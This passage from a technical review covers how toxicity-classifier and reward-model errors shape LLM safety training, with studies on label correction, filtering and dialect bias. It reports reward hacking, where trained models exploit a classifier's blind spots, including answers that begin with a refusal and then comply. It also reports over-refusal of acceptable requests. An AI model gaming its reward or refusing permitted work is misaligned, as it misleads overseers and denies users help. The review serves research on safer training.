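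*R*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> φ<sub>i</sub>(*x*, *y*),

where *R* is the ordinary helpfulness reward, φ<sub>i</sub> is usually the probability of a "yes" to question *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight. The researchers generated good and bad answers to each prompt and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked them as the policy required. A refusal therefore gains reward on a request for hateful content and loses it on a question about a word's history.

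People who knew the policy well compared the result with two other models:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Using the rules reduced safety a little but led to far fewer needless refusals. It required only 518 hand-labelled answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. However, the grader had to be a strong model. The largest one answered 94% of the questions correctly, and the next largest only 75%.

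### How training finds the classifier's mistakes

When a classifier filters a dataset, its mistakes affect only the texts already there. If it misses 11% of toxic examples, those examples stay in. In reinforcement learning, the answers that the classifier catches become rarer, while those it misses earn a high reward and can become more common. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. It requires no intent, because training reinforces wrongly rewarded answers that the model produces by chance. Scores that are wrongly low also affect the model's behaviour, so a reward model that marks down a dialect teaches the language model to avoid it.

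Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Jev-as-a-Reward* using Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. They first ran it on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Jev rated 30 of them (11.2%) safe with at least 93% confidence, but never flagged a harmless answer with that much confidence. So training could exploit all of its most confident mistakes.

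They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with two rewards based on the same classifier, Jev. One reward was 1 − *p*, where *p* is Jev's probability of harm. The other was 1 when *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They used another guard model, Qwen3Guard, to find harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. With the probability reward, such answers fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts in the main run. With the yes-or-no reward, they rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs.

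The yes-or-no reward gives an answer with a 45% chance of being harmful as much credit as one with a 1% chance, so training doesn't push the model away from borderline answers. In 92% of the eight-answer groups for harmful prompts, every answer also got the same reward, so the model learned nothing from comparing them. The standard HarmBench test would not have revealed the problem, since the model still complied with fewer harmful requests than before training.

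Even with the better reward, the harm that Jev caught usually shrank faster than the harm it missed, so missed harm made up a growing share of the remaining harm. The absolute numbers are probably too high, because when two annotators read a sample of the answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, they judged only 13% to be harmful, and they often disagreed.

Lee and colleagues also tried WildGuard as the source of the reward. In one of the two runs, confidently passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, as measured by a second judge, gpt-oss-120b. Most of the answers behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer who relied on it alone would have missed the change.

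These blind spots exist before training starts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies the same problem with maths questions, measuring how quickly training exploits wrong answers that the judge would have accepted from the start. A developer can therefore look for a classifier's confident mistakes before training, as Lee and colleagues did with Jev.

### Needless refusals

Refusals are rarely toxic, so a reward for safety can teach a model to refuse too much. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety rankings got a perfect safety score but refused every acceptable request in their test set. The rankings contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, because annotators had often left refusals out of the poor answers to acceptable requests. This imbalance caused the excessive refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the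 reward model's training data. The table above shows the model after the researchers added examples of bad refusals and retrained it. It still refused about 15% of acceptable requests.

Lee and colleagues rewarded their models for not refusing harmless prompts. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate still rose from 18% to 48% in one run and to 77% in another, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell. The table shows both Llama runs for each reward.

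| Reward for Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests that succeeded (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | Preferred to the untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 29% | 29% | – |
| Probability | 4%, 15% | 26%, 16% | 23%, 34% |
| Yes or no | 16%, 17% | 9%, 24% | 28%, 34% |
| Probability, with a second judge for uncertain cases | 2%, 10% | 50%, 39% | 17%, 26% |
| Probability, plus helpfulness | 2%, 3% | 43%, 23% | 59%, 53% |

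The large differences between runs with the same reward mean that a single run says little about a method.

Some refusals come from harmless phrases that appear in harmful training prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the examples "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are ordinary words in database programming. It extracts such phrases and uses them to write harmless training prompts. In a test with Llama 2, adding these prompts led to far fewer needless refusals than adding general instructions did, and the model still became safer. For slurs, a developer could add questions about etymology, translation and how to report abuse.

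### Second judges, new labels and drift penalties

Using several classifiers helps only where their mistakes differ. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the models made similar errors. Today's safety classifiers also make similar errors. Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, WildGuard missed 16 and Llama Guard 3 missed 15. If Llama Guard 3's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3.

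Larger models did not solve this either. Lee and colleagues had people identify ten harmful answers that Jev had passed with high confidence. GPT-4o mini, the second judge in the table, caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one. A second judge used only for uncertain cases would not have been given these answers anyway.

Extra classifiers are still useful for checking results. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) compares methods of reducing toxicity. It trains models against one hate speech classifier, then scores them with that classifier and three others. The same methods performed best under all four, so the result does not depend on quirks of the training classifier.

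As training changes the language model, it writes answers unlike those the reward model learned from, a problem that fresh labels address. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in which they collected new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrained the reward model and trained the language model again. Over-optimisation decreased, but most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Combining the labels from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. The experiment used small models, with a larger reward model in place of human annotators.

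Developers also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues give the usual form of the reward as

*R*(*x*, *y*) − β log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*)).

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is again the starting model's probability, so an answer that has become ten times as likely since training began loses 2.3β. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with this penalty than without it. The penalty was unnecessary with a reward model trained to give cautious scores. In *ODIN* (2024), however, a large penalty stopped answers from growing needlessly long but also made them worse, because the model could not move far from where it started.

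*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty can also fail if a few answers get enormously inflated rewards. It proposes a reward that stays between 0 and 1, as a classifier's probability does, which limits the reward that any one mistake can produce.

### Rewarding safe and useful answers

The remaining approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to give a bare refusal less reward than a safe answer that helps. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A serious violation has *s* = 0, so it gets no reward however helpful it is. If the model can't safely do what the user asked, it can still get a high *h* by explaining why and offering a useful alternative.

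In the slur example, the formula still gives the vague answer a higher reward if *s* is one minus the toxicity score. The full history gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and the vague answer gets 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If *s* instead comes from a judge applying a policy that allows the quotation, both answers get *s* = 1 and the full history scores higher, by 0.9 to 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues compared this reward with refusal training in two otherwise similar models. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated both models' answers to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour. They considered 90% of answers safe from the model trained with this reward, compared with 87% from the refusal-trained model. They found the reward-trained model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The reward-trained model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower.

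In experiments by Lee and colleagues, adding helpfulness to the reward also worked well for Llama. It produced the only models that were preferable to the original, according to the language model that judged the answers. However, needless refusals persisted, reaching 43% in one run, and Qwen2.5 7B remained less helpful than before training.

Developers can also apply the toxicity score only where they expect harm. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) used OpenAI's moderation scores to reward safe answers to harmful prompts, and rewarded only helpfulness on harmless ones. They also rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning before it gave a safe answer. Adding this reward to the one for the final answer raised a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer from 0.892 to 0.930 out of 1.

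With separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, the model incurs no toxicity penalty for answering a question about a slur's history, as long as the developer has labelled the question harmless. If a classifier sorts the prompts and labels the question harmful, the model again gets a higher reward for a vague answer.

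## Finding wrong labels and measuring their effect on the model

The labelling classifier's mistakes affect filtering, rewriting and reward training. Before training, a developer can measure how common these mistakes are by having people recheck some of the labels. A label is wrong if it differs from the one the labelling policy would give when applied correctly, so the people rechecking need to know the policy well. They should also choose their own label before seeing the original.

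### Rechecking a sample by hand

Suppose a reviewer rechecks 400 labels chosen at random and finds that 24 of them, or 6%, are wrong. The 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a sample of *n* is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) = 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points, so the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 3.7% and 8.3%. The margin is the same for a dataset of 50,000 examples as for one of two million. Reducing it to one point would take about 2,200 labels.

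This formula fails when errors are very rare. If all 400 sampled labels are right, it gives a margin of zero, although up to 0.9% of the dataset could still be wrong. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used it for datasets that record whether a text agrees with its source. In one sample of 160 examples, they found that 21.2% were wrong, and the interval's lower bound for the full dataset was 15.8%.

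An overall error rate is a poor guide to how many toxic texts a classifier misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, the classifier wrongly flagged 2,940 and missed 400 of the 2,000 toxic texts. A random sample of 400 texts would contain about 12 of the wrongly flagged texts but only one or two of the missed ones, and one such sample in five would contain no missed texts.

This table shows how much it helps to read more texts from just below the cut-off, using an invented split of the unflagged texts into two score ranges.

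| Unflagged texts | Number | Missed toxic texts | Expected finds in 400 random texts | Expected finds in 200 texts from each range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 5,000 | 250 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Lower scores | 90,460 | 150 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

To estimate the total from the weighted sample, the developer counts each text from the upper range as 25 texts and each from the lower range as 452. Finding ten toxic texts in the upper range suggests that about 250 were missed there. But even if the reviewers find no toxic texts in the sample from the lower range, up to 1.8% of that range, or about 1,650 texts, could still be toxic. The weighted sample is a good way to find labels to correct, but a firm estimate of recall still requires reading many texts from the lower range.

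### Using language models to choose what to recheck

Scores near the cut-off identify uncertain labels, but the classifier can also assign a wrong label with high confidence. Comparing its labels with those of other models may reveal these errors. Nahum and colleagues relabelled their data with four language models, using four prompts for each, and averaged the probabilities. The models' labels differed from the original labels on 17.5% to 39.4% of examples, depending on the dataset. Two experts then rechecked the disputed examples without seeing either label.

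Depending on the dataset, between 28% and 62% of the labels that the models disagreed with were wrong. Disagreement is therefore a reason to recheck a label, but not to change it automatically. When the models were more than 95% confident, the share of wrong labels rose to over two-thirds. Removing or reversing the labels that the models confidently disagreed with improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%. The experts did not recheck labels that the models agreed with, so any mistakes the models shared with the original annotators remain.

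Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a similar division of labour for safety data in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*. They combined 32,460 examples from nine datasets, including ToxicChat and WildGuard's data, under a single list of 15 categories of harm. The old labels followed different policies, so the researchers relabelled every example. Three language models from different companies agreed on 20,133 examples, and the researchers accepted these labels without a human check. Human annotators decided the other 12,327.

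The experiments with second judges showed that safety classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the unanimous labels are the weak point. Having people recheck 400 of these 20,133 labels would have added little to the cost.

Test labels can also be wrong. *GLiGuard* (2026) includes a manual review of a guard model's apparent errors on five benchmarks. Many were real errors, such as flagging a figurative "burn it down", but a substantial share came from ambiguous or arguably incorrect benchmark labels.

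### Estimating errors from similar texts

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, estimate how many labels are wrong without having any correct ones for comparison. They describe the errors with a transition matrix, *T*, which gives the probability of each label for each true category. For the classifier in the example, it is

| True category | Labelled acceptable | Labelled toxic |
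|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Toxic | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If every label were right, *T* would be the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The credibility of the labels measures how close *T* is to *I*:

Ψ = 1 − ‖*T* − *I*‖ / √(2*K*).

Here *K* is the number of categories, and ‖*T* − *I*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. In the example, this is

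√(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.286,

so the credibility is 1 − 0.286 / 2, or about 0.86.

Credibility does not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. A classifier with 97% recall that wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable texts would also score 0.86. On the 100,000 texts, it would miss 60 toxic ones but wrongly flag 19,600 acceptable ones. A developer should therefore look at *T* itself before deciding how to use the labels.

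To estimate *T*, Zhu and colleagues convert each text into an embedding and find its nearest neighbours, the texts with the most similar embeddings. They assume that a text and its two nearest neighbours belong to the same true category, and that an error in one label does not make an error in the others more likely. With two categories, the calculation comes down to three equations. As before, *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of acceptable texts flagged:

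- the share of texts labelled toxic is *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*;
- the share where the text and one neighbour are both labelled toxic is *br*² + (1 − *b*)*f*²;
- the share where the text and both neighbours are labelled toxic is *br*³ + (1 − *b*)*f*³.

In the example, these shares are 4.54%, 1.37% and 1.03%. A developer can measure them without knowing any text's true category, then solve for *b*, *r* and *f*, assuming that *r* is larger than *f*. If the toxic labels were scattered at random, only 0.2% of texts would be labelled toxic along with their nearest neighbour. The actual share is much higher because toxic texts form clusters, and the developer can use the labels inside a cluster to work out how many of its members the classifier missed.

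The method then ranks the labels by how well each matches the labels of the text's nearest neighbours. Suppose a text is labelled acceptable but nine of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled toxic. Its label scores 0.1 / √(0.1² + 0.9²), or 0.11. If only one neighbour were labelled toxic, the label would score 0.99.

The method selects the labels with the lowest scores as suspected errors, and *T* determines how many. In the example, about 400 of the 95,460 texts labelled acceptable and 2,940 of the 4,540 labelled toxic are expected to be mislabelled, so the method selects that many from the bottom of each ranking.

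### What the corrections achieved

Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 11 datasets that they built from five public collections. It flagged an average of 6.16% of labels as wrong, ranging from 2.2% for obscenity in Jigsaw's Civil Comments to 15.1% for a collection of conversations from Anthropic. One flagged answer listed insults for French people but was labelled safe. Another said that there is no legal way to hack Amazon for free books but was labelled unsafe.

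The highest error rates are partly due to how the researchers converted the data. The Anthropic collection records which of two conversations is less harmful. The researchers labelled that conversation harmless and the other harmful, although both may be harmful. In a second Anthropic collection, where 12.4% of the labels were suspect, they gave each exchange the label of the whole conversation, so a harmless opening could be labelled harmful. Developers who turn preference data into labels for single answers will probably get similar errors.

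People did not check most of the labels that the method flagged as suspect. For Civil Comments, reviewers rechecked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 others, and found 415 wrong labels among the flagged comments and 189 among the others. The paper's conclusion that the method detected 69% of the errors holds only for this sample, in which half the comments were flagged. In the full dataset, about 5% were. If 41.5% of the flagged labels and 18.9% of the rest were wrong, then about 20% of all the labels were wrong and the method found only about a tenth of those errors. Some of that 20% is probably ordinary disagreement between annotators, because the study counted a comment as toxic when as few as 30% of Jigsaw's raters had called it toxic.

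Applying every correction automatically would also have caused a lot of over-flagging. The proposed corrections would have changed 903 of the 1,000 suspect labels from non-toxic to toxic, but the reviewers agreed with only 342 of these changes. They agreed with 73 of the 97 changes in the other direction. The ranking is still useful for choosing which comments people should read. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it saves about 90% of the work of finding missed toxic comments, assuming that these make up 3% of the dataset. At 15%, the same calculation gives a saving of about 54%.

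The researchers then trained two language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019), to classify texts using either the original or the corrected labels. This table includes only test examples where the two sets of labels agreed.

| Test | BERT, original labels | BERT, corrected labels | GPT-2, original labels | GPT-2, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity in Civil Comments (F1) | 72.5 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 73.7 |
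| Severe toxicity in Civil Comments (F1) | 8.3 | 26.5 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| BeaverTails conversations (accuracy) | 91.6 | 92.1 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data (accuracy) | 48.0 | 63.2 | 52.2 | 61.5 |

The gains were largest where models trained on the original labels did little better than guessing, as on Anthropic's harmlessness data, where guessing would have scored about 50%. On BeaverTails, where the original labels were already good, the gain was a point or less. These experiments are evidence that correcting labels produces a better classifier, but they did not test whether a chatbot fine-tuned on the corrected data writes less toxic text.

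### Random errors

Models can learn well even when some labels are randomly wrong. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reversed some of the positive and negative labels on reviews before fine-tuning three language models. Reversing 20% of the labels reduced accuracy by 0.6 to 3.7 percentage points, and reversing 40% reduced it by 9 to 37 points. Llama 2 did slightly better with 30% of its labels reversed than with none, so differences of about one point probably mean little.

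Random errors do limited damage because the model learns from many similar examples. Suppose a classifier flags every toxic text with probability *r* and every acceptable text with probability *f*, whatever the text contains. A model trained on its labels learns to predict

*f* + (*r* − *f*)*p*,

where *p* is the probability that the text is really toxic. With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.03, a text that is certainly toxic gets 0.80 and one that is certainly acceptable gets 0.03. The scores are too low for toxic texts, but the ranking is right, and more data makes it more precise.

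Filtering doesn't benefit from this averaging, because every toxic example mislabelled as safe goes into the training data unchanged. Rathi and Radford measured the effect when they studied removing medical knowledge from pretraining data. With their best labels, their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

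They then reversed some of the classifier's labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and reversing a tenth of its labels would raise this to about 19%. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters on text filtered with these worse labels. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases had less effect once errors were common.

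Rathi and Radford's solution is to combine a lower cut-off with a larger model. The lower cut-off removes nearly all the medical text along with much other text, and the larger model can learn the other subjects from what remains. In their experiments this came close to the best available trade-off, but removing more text also made the models somewhat worse at everything. They tested the lower cut-offs with their original classifier, not with the reversed labels, so their conclusion that bad classifiers can still be good filters is partly an extrapolation.

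The solution may also work less well for toxicity in fine-tuning, because a dataset may have only a few hundred good answers about racism and an aggressive cut-off could remove most of them.

### Systematic errors

Classifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar texts, so their errors are rarely random and more data does not cancel them. The noise study cites earlier work in which BERT performed well with randomly reversed labels but much worse with realistic errors that depended on the text.

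Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 toxic texts in the example are polite stereotypes. If the classifier catches 10% of these and 88% of the other toxic texts, its overall recall is still 80%. But its labels mark 90% of the polite stereotypes as acceptable, so a model trained on them learns to treat such texts as acceptable, and more examples labelled the same way reinforce this error. A random sample of 400 labels would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 180 missed stereotypes.

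Comparing each text's label with those of its neighbours does not solve this and could make it worse. The texts most similar to a polite stereotype are probably other polite stereotypes, nearly all labelled acceptable. The comparison would therefore miss the 180 wrong labels and flag the 20 correct ones, which an automatic correction could then reverse.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can vary between texts and suggest grouping similar texts so that a single *T* fits each group. But the labels alone cannot distinguish a group of toxic texts of which the classifier catches only 10% from a group of acceptable texts of which it wrongly flags 10%.

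Someone who knows the policy therefore has to choose the kinds of text to check and have people read a sample of each, for instance 100 polite stereotypes and 100 quoted slurs. The samples should come from a source other than the classifier's flags, such as a keyword search or a list of texts written for the purpose. The developer can then calculate recall for each kind. The Optimus experiments found that how much a blind spot matters also depends on how common the missed harm is.

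### Testing whether corrections matter

A developer can measure how wrong labels affect the model by fine-tuning it once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones, keeping everything else the same. A third run with the same number of labels changed at random would show whether any difference comes from the corrections themselves. If the budget allows, the developer should train each version more than once.

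The tests also need repeating, because a single test can miss highly toxic answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers tested the same fine-tuned model five times after each pass through the training data. Its average toxicity score was fairly low, at around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. Given the same prompt, a model once refused and criticised the user, and another time made racist and xenophobic comments about international students.

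That experiment used Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, as training data. Correcting toxicity labels would have done little to prevent these comments, because examples can weaken a model's safety without being toxic.

### Harmless examples that weaken safety

A content label describes what is in a text, which may differ from what the text teaches a model. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier, which finds tokens containing medical knowledge, may select some that contribute little to a model's medical ability and miss others that contribute a lot but contain no medical knowledge.

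Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, developed a method called LARF that tries to predict an example's effect on safety. They first look for the layer of the model that matters most for refusals, by making each layer's weights slightly stronger or weaker and counting how the number of refusals changes. They then record the model's internal activations at this layer for two sets of examples, which pair the same harmful requests with either harmful answers or refusals. Each training example gets the score

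similarity to the harmful answers − similarity to the refusals.

To test the scores, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, another collection of ordinary instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 3.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The rate rose to 18.5% after training on random examples and to 39% after training on the highest-scoring examples. It fell to 0% after training on the lowest-scoring examples.

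The high-scoring examples were mostly long answers, many of them organised as lists. They averaged about 350 tokens for Llama 3.1, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that models usually refuse harmful requests briefly, so training on long, detailed answers disrupts this pattern.

A guard model does not reliably find such examples. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama Guard 3 with its own method, which measures how far each answer would push the model towards compliance. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 benchmark that Llama 3 complied with after training on 1,000 examples.

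| Training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 12.75 | 12.75 |
| Random | 36.75 | 37.00 |
| Ranked safest by Llama Guard 3 | 18.75 | 66.75 |
| Ranked safest by DataShield | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Ranked riskiest by DataShield | 63.75 | 91.00 |

Fine-tuning on the Dolly examples that Llama Guard rated safest made the model much less safe. It is less certain that these examples were worse than random ones, because Li and colleagues got 55%, not 37%, in a similar test with random Dolly examples. Both studies also used Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the trained models' answers. The gap between 66.75% and 2% is still too large for these problems to explain easily.

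Zhang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but had become more inclined to comply with any request. The riskiest examples included a reflective answer about parenting, which no toxicity policy would prohibit, and advice on faking a fever to miss school, which some policies might. Short factual answers, such as that cats do not have wings, carried little risk.

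Removing the riskiest examples helps but does not fully restore safety. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 2,000 examples ranked riskiest from a set of 10,000 Dolly examples, Llama 3.1's compliance with HarmBench requests after fine-tuning fell from 80% to 37.5%. It had been 9.5% before any fine-tuning. LARF's gains were smaller on specialised data. It reduced Llama 3's compliance with DirectHarm4 requests from 28% to 22% after training on code, and from 18.75% to 18% after training on mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that filtering alone cannot prevent the loss of safety and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

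An example's risk can also vary between models. Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) developed a different method, also called DataShield, that averages risk scores from three models so that developers can reuse the scores for other models. They tested it on four models that had not contributed to the scores. After ordinary training on Alpaca, Phi-3 Medium complied with 76% of HarmBench requests. Removing a random fifth of the examples reduced this only to 70.2%, while removing the fifth with the highest risk scores reduced it to 23.5%. Keeping all the examples but excluding the riskiest fifth of the answer segments from the loss reduced it to 17.1%.

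Another advantage of masking risky examples is that deleting them also removes many of the conversations that a general chatbot needs to learn from. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of Dolly, brainstorming and open-ended questions were much more common among the riskiest examples than among the safest. The risk scores do not replace toxicity labels, since a short insult may do little to make a model more compliant but still teach it to insult people.

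## Over-flagging of dialects, identity terms and reclaimed words

Labelling classifiers make some of their most consistent mistakes on harmless text by or about minorities. They flag it because it contains group names, dialect features, or reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection.

### How a harmless word becomes a sign of abuse

The best-known example is the sentence "I am a gay man". An early Jigsaw classifier gave it an unreasonably high toxicity score, and Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the mistake to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In test comments from the same source, 9.6% were toxic. If the training data had the same base rate,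 the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 0.58,

or 58%. The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual".

People use the word "gay" so often in attacks that a classifier can get most of the comments containing it right by treating the word itself as evidence of abuse. This would happen even if every label in the data were correct. The classifier would need many more harmless examples to learn that the rest of the sentence matters.

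Wrong labels add to the problem with dialects. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 crowd-labelled tweets. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. In the smaller dataset, this estimate correlated with the label "offensive" (0.42) but hardly at all with "hate speech", which suggests that annotators mistook the dialect for rudeness more than for hatred. Classifiers trained on such data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive as other tweets.

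Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all of them, so the problem was not limited to one team's annotators.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify because the same word can be an attack or a greeting depending on who writes it. In HateCheck, a 2021 set of short test cases for hate speech classifiers, the classifiers labelled only about 18% to 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

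Errors also differ between languages. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) reports that Perspective scored a Hindi insult at 0.10 and its English equivalent at 0.97, and notes that people in many countries mix languages and spellings that rarely appear in training data. By contrast, *Toxic Bias* (2023) reports that Perspective overestimates the toxicity of German text.

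### What the filtered model loses

Two studies from 2021 examined how these errors affect language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2 less toxic. One was fine-tuning on comments labelled non-toxic, which is similar to deleting flagged examples. The others used labelled data to steer or filter the model's output.

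They measured the damage with perplexity, which is exp(*L* / *n*) for a text of *n* tokens with total loss *L*. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. One steering method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, the variety used for comparison, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

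The dialect test used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one of them in African American English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English versions. With another steering method at its strongest setting, the ratio reached almost 400. Few developers would accept a model damaged that badly, but the gap grew with every method as the treatment got stronger.

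Crowd workers then compared the treated models with the original on 50 prompts in each dialect. The treated models were less toxic, but they continued the African American English prompts less fluently and tended to change the subject. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general decline probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed web documents with Perspective scores above a cut-off and pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the rest. The third column shows how often Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt as toxic.

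| Cut-off | Documents kept | Toxic at least once | Loss per token, least toxic documents | Loss per token, most toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The last step removed more than half of the remaining documents for a gain of three percentage points. The resulting model predicted web text about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data that was less than a third of its size.

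Filtering also affected groups unevenly. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about actresses. It had also predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans (a loss of 3.46 against 3.68), but filtering worsened its predictions most on text about Hispanic Americans. The filter therefore created new gaps between groups and widened old ones, such as the one between African American and white-aligned English.

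A small gap in loss can hide serious damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens rises by no more than −log ε / *n*. If a filter let through only one in a hundred texts about actresses, the loss on texts of 100 tokens would rise by at most 0.046, although the model would hardly ever produce such a text.

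Over-flagging becomes a bigger problem when the classifier that did the filtering is also used for testing. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that Perspective scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay", and human raters judged most of the high-scoring outputs from strongly treated models to be non-toxic. Perspective also scored the most heavily filtered model as toxic more often after prompts in African American English (22%) than after white-aligned ones (14%), while human raters found similar, very low levels for both. A developer who trusted these scores might filter more heavily and remove even more harmless text about gay people and in African American English.

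These were small models, and neither study filtered a modern fine-tuning set. But the mechanism also applies to fine-tuning, where examples that mention a particular group can be scarce even before filtering.

### Reward models and dialect

Reward models can further disadvantage African American English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They rewrote the prompts and answers in the dialect, which they call African American Language, using rules based on its grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models chose the better answer less often in the rewritten version. The average drop was four percentage points and the largest was seven. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models.

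In one example, the prompt asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model preferred a refusal when the prompt was in standard English, but preferred the answer that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Reinforcement learning with this reward model could therefore make a chatbot less safe for people who write in the dialect.

The evidence that reward models penalise the dialect itself is mixed. All 17 gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer than to the rewritten one. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. The rewritten answers may have scored lower because they sounded odd. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the naturalness of the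 results at only 3 out of 5. The human texts were also a poor test, because most were social media posts with no prompt for the reward model to score them against.

The reward models also preferred standard English answers when the prompt was in dialect. It is less clear that this is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect. The drop in accuracy is more concerning, because a user who gets a worse answer loses out whatever dialect it is in.

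The effects can add up over several stages of training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining data, and that reward models then penalise it again. It also notes that language models can have a hidden prejudice against people who write in the dialect.

### Whether newer classifiers still do this

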